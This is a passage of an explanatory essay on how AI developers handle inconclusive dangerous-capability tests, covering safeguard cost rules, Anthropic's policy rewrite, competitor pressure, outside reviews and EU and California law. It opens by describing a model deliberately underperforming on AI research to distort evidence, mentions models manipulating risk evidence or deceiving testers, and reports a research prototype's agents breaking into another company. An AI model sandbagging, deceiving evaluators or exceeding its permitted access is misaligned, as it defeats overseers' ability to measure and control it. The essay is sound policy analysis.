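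A model that held back on AI research could distort all four kinds of evidence. It would get lower task scores, disappoint the employees who used it, save them less time and contribute less to the company's progress. Holding back consistently in ordinary work is harder than failing a recognisable test, but someone who had never seen the model try its best might not notice. Anthropic warns of a related danger at its own threshold, where AI systems may be doing much of the research and analysis behind the risk assessment. It recommends that developers then consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

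### Can a trend warn early enough?

Suppose that AI progress doubles in pace on January 1, with Anthropic's example of a ninefold gain as the normal year.

| Time since the change | Gain at the normal pace | Gain at the doubled pace | Lead over the normal trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 3 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| 12 months | 9 times | 81 times | 9 times |

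After three months, the company's best model is ahead of the old trend by a factor of 1.7 in effective compute. That lead is too small to stand out, since a single cheap improvement in tools or prompting can add more. By six months the lead is clearer, but the company has already made a year's progress at the old pace. If faster research also leads to better research models, the pace will by then be more than double the old one.

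Anthropic's policy reduces this delay by covering a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed, so the company can act on even an informal forecast. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording for acceleration applied only once a model had already made progress substantially faster, so the company has to rely on its alert thresholds for early warning.

Confirming that a model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold would take even longer if the company relied on measured progress. OpenAI's example is a new generation of model every four weeks, sustained for several months. After three months at that speed, OpenAI would have produced three generations, which would have taken over a year at the 2024 pace. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold is too permissive compared with Anthropic's doubling, and that OpenAI defines neither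 a "generational" improvement nor "several months". OpenAI could get an earlier warning from the other Critical criterion, a superhuman research scientist, but only if it had a test for one.

The same critique proposes tracking the length of task a model can complete half the time, with two months as the limit. This is a better early signal, because a model must handle long tasks before it can transform a company's research. METR's 2025 estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about seven doublings short of two working months. However, testers would need tasks that take people two months, and would have to pay skilled people to complete enough of them to calibrate the measure. Without such tasks, models would saturate this measure too, long before reaching the limit.

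Productivity should also rise before overall progress does, so staff estimates of it could give some warning, even though they are imprecise. Anthropic's staff estimates rose from a median of about 1.25 times with Sonnet 4.5 to twice with Opus 4.6 and about four times with Mythos Preview, in well under a year. Under the square-root assumption, the threshold corresponds to a ninefold productivity gain, a little more than one doubling above the Mythos Preview estimate. If returns diminish more slowly than the square root implies, Mythos Preview may already have been over the threshold.

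## What should follow when a capability cannot be ruled out?

After an inconclusive result, a developer still has to decide whether to release the model with its existing protections, build stronger ones first, or hold the model back. Running more tests is also a decision, because it delays the release while staff may already be using the model inside the company.

### When are safeguards worth their cost?

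Safeguards are worth adding when, on average, they would prevent a larger loss than they cost:

p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, and L is the average loss if it is over the threshold and has no extra safeguards. The safeguards would prevent a share e of that loss, and C is their cost, including what legitimate users lose when they are blocked.

The vault model that failed its exam had a 15% or a 4% chance of being over the threshold, depending on how many dangerous models the exam missed. Suppose better filters would prevent 80% of the loss that a model over the threshold would cause. At 15%, the filters are worth buying if that loss exceeds about 8 times their cost, because 1 ÷ (0.15 × 0.8) = 8.3. At 4%, the loss has to exceed about 31 times their cost.

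For the worst harms, the expected loss can easily exceed 31 times the cost of filters. If a model over the threshold had a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $1 billion. With a 4% chance that the model is over the threshold, filters that cost $10 million would prevent an expected $32 million in losses. A pause that cost $500 million would not be worth it even if that chance were 15%, because it would prevent at most an expected $150 million. The same doubt about a model can therefore justify filters but not a pause.

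The rule also helps a developer decide whether to run another test. In the earlier example, a second failed test with independent errors lowered the probability from 15% to about 7%. This reduction changes the decision only if the loss is between about 8 and 18 times the cost of the filters. If the loss is 100 times the cost, the developer should add the filters whether the model passes or fails, so the second test only delays them.

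The developer has to guess most of these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that companies lack clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or linking capabilities to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' scaling policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, which rates AI risk management. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

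The rule also ignores who bears the costs and losses. The developer and its customers bear most of the cost of safeguards, while most of the loss would fall on people who had no say in the release. A company that counted only its own losses would add too few safeguards.

Finally, the rule considers each release separately and treats an irreversible catastrophe as just a large loss. If a developer clears ten models, each with an independent 4% chance of being over the threshold, the chance that at least one is over it is 34%. Someone who thinks no company should keep taking such risks would want safeguards at lower probabilities than the rule suggests.

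### Who should have to prove what?

One position is that a developer should assume a model has a dangerous capability until it has ruled the capability out. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or had the stronger safeguards in place. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the model, data and staff needed to settle the question. But the company will sometimes pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

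The opposite position is that a developer should act only on positive evidence of danger. Google DeepMind comes closest to this, because under its rules a model counts as an acceptable risk unless an assessment indicates that it has reached a listed level. Safeguards do have drawbacks, since filters on biology questions block students and researchers as well as attackers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about laws in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They warn that governments that respond too early may lock in ineffective policies, though delay could leave society exposed.

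But positive evidence of a capability may come too late or never. Anthropic's uplift study of Claude Opus 4 could not have reached its own threshold for serious concern, no matter how dangerous the model was. OpenAI discovered its research prototype's capabilities when the model's agents broke into another company.

A developer can also rely less on thresholds and argue from the total risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose a model over the threshold would cause a loss L without safeguards. One model has a 60% chance of being over the threshold, but its safeguards prevent 95% of the loss. Another has a 15% chance and no safeguards. The expected loss is 3% of L for the first model and 15% for the second, so the first is safer to release even though it is more likely to be over the threshold. A policy based only on capability would get this wrong. Under this approach, though, no particular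 result forces the developer to act, because the developer can always set one uncertain judgement against another. Someone therefore has to be able to say that the argument has failed.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic moved to the total-risk approach in version 3.0, in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to add protections while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. The company concedes that this has not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

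Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't make a good case that the risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. Claude Opus 4 was in this zone when Anthropic added its precautionary safeguards in May 2025. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects models to stay in the grey zone for a long time, and thinks a company that paused there would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

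Under the old policy, Anthropic would have needed protection against state-backed thieves if it had declared that a model had crossed its next thresholds for weapons or AI research. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without a pause or something close to one. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

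This is unusually good evidence about how negative findings come about, because its source is a senior Anthropic insider who defends the company. The decision rule treats p and C as separate numbers, but at Anthropic the burden of a positive finding was putting pressure on the estimate of how likely such a finding was.

Making a positive finding less burdensome for Anthropic is a reasonable response, but Anthropic could also have let someone who would not bear that burden make the finding. Karnofsky's complaint is also mostly about safeguards that he thought nobody could build in time. He believes the old policy worked where the safeguards were achievable, because it led Anthropic to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks than it otherwise would have. Anthropic could have kept its old default for safeguards it knew how to build and dropped only the implied promise to pause.

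Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading company would significantly slow its work on its own because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its work when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. This is only a partial counterexample, because the pause was short and the Hugging Face break-in also contributed to it. Still, OpenAI did act on an inconclusive result, and it released the model within a month.

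### How critics responded

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, whose assessment GovAI published, viewed the new policy negatively at first but became more positive. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They doubt that a report in which Anthropic judges the risk too high but still justifies deployment will get the same public reaction as a pause. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, but warn that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

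Others objected that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed revisions, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

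The old text did allow Anthropic to change its commitments, but a promise is little use to outsiders if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. Outsiders need to know before the test what the company will do if the result is unclear.

SaferAI's December 2025 scores cover Anthropic's earlier policy, not version 3. That policy ranked first among the 12 companies' policies, with 34% against a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues gave it full marks for scheduling tests by both time and computing power, which version 3.4 no longer does. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Version 3.4 does better on this because it lets its reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.

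The criticism extends to other companies. In July 2026, seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that all four had weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers still gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes don't make clear who has authority to decide.

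### What if a competitor has the same capability?

If a rival sells an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers can use that one, and the vault developer's filters prevent less harm. If the filters prevent 20% of the loss instead of 80%, then at a 15% probability, the loss has to exceed about 33 times the filters' cost to justify using them, up from about 8 times. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to consider what competitors do.

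But every developer can reason this way. If five companies have similar models, each may conclude that its own filters would achieve little while the other four have none. Then no company adds filters, even though filters on all five models would have prevented most of the loss.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The burden of proof is on OpenAI, but OpenAI also decides whether it has met that burden. The judgement about overall risk is another negative finding, since OpenAI has to conclude that a less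 protected model would add little danger.

Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. According to GovAI, the second version also allowed one if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Under both versions, Anthropic started with strong protections and needed a reason to weaken them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and has promised to strengthen them in certain circumstances.

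Those circumstances are narrow. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that have crossed its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will, it will delay development until it has a strong safety argument. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches their efforts. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. If it is unsure about its competitors or its own model, neither promise clearly applies, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

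The current version is better on disclosure. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because competitors would impose much of that risk anyway, it must publicly explain this comparison with competitors. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the Risk Report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company.

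Some companies build a comparison with competitors into the threshold. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's criterion for stopping development requires a model to "uniquely enable" a threat. On a literal reading, if two companies had models with the same dangerous ability, neither would meet that criterion. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry over time.

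### Who can check a negative finding?

Anthropic believes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Under its own policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make those decisions.

The policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable only after crossing the threshold for automated research, so a finding that a model is below that threshold does not require a full external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

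Karnofsky explains that the company had almost no experience with such reviews, and that it would be hard to respond publicly if a reviewer made unfair claims about confidential material. He concedes that the requirement should ideally apply earlier. Anthropic has also arranged reviews that were not required. The table shows how METR's access has changed.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
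|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report on automated research, published in May | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Could veto the review or redact it |
| Review of the August report on misalignment, published in October | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact it |
| Review of the August report on automated research, published in November | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information |
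| Team working inside Anthropic, announced in October | Access similar to an employee's | No veto |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in their October misalignment review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks. A veto could still influence what reviewers are willing to write, and readers would never see a review that a company had blocked.

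METR (2026) agreed with the February report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but considered the report's evidence inadequate. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It was reassured by its own tests and by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. That public use came too late to inform the release decision, and releasing a model that might be dangerous is a poor way to check whether it is.

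Much of METR's criticism concerns the survey of 16 employees described in the previous section. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer available on the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Under the decision rule, safeguards that prevent 80% of the loss are worth adopting at 45% if the loss is at least about 3 times their cost, but at 1% only if it is at least 125 times their cost. METR also learned that one of the employees Anthropic followed up with had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

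With more access, METR disagreed about the capability itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after that date. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and it released Mythos 5.2 the same month. A review this slow can't correct the decision it examines, though it can improve the next assessment.

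In both reviews of automated research, METR agreed that the risk was low but doubted the company's case about capability. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1's weapons finding and of Google DeepMind's scheming argument had similar doubts about the evidence they examined. If a company reports only that reviewers agreed with its conclusion, it leaves out their doubts, which are more informative than the agreement.

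METR's independence is also in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants METR.

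METR's public disagreements count against the idea that social ties keep it quiet. The objection that its evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators now work at Anthropic and can publish without the company's approval. They can warn the public about a release, but Anthropic's policy gives them no power to stop it.

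Developers also choose who gets access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and requires that evaluators hold no equity in Anthropic. Yet *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not give the UK's AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Testers who get access may still have little time, as METR did with OpenAI's o1. An outside check on a negative finding means little unless the tester has enough time to try to overturn it.

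### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Singer and colleagues explain that government bodies can then verify the companies' claims, and that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. They also think California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less under the law. A court could recognise a broken commitment to match a realistic attacker's elicitation, but could hardly find that a developer had broken a commitment to "appropriate" elicitation. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling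 Policy would not necessarily breach the framework that California enforces.

The European Union asks for more in its voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could achieve, and for steps to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, developers must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. This margin covers most of what a safety buffer has to allow for, but the Code doesn't specify how large it must be.

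Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to Martino Lena, the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Unlike invited reviewers, it therefore has the legal power to test a model even if the developer objects.

Martino Lena objects that developers still decide which of their judgements to disclose and how to describe them. For instance, OpenAI chose which kind of error to prefer when it counted Astra's refusals as right answers, but the system card does not distinguish this choice from a technical step. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such choices and to require them to explain each one.

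That would be especially useful for negative findings, which depend on where the developer set the cutoff and when it stopped trying to raise the score. The office could also ask how much of the safety margin was meant to cover weak elicitation, then rerun one of the failed tests with a larger budget to see whether that allowance was enough.
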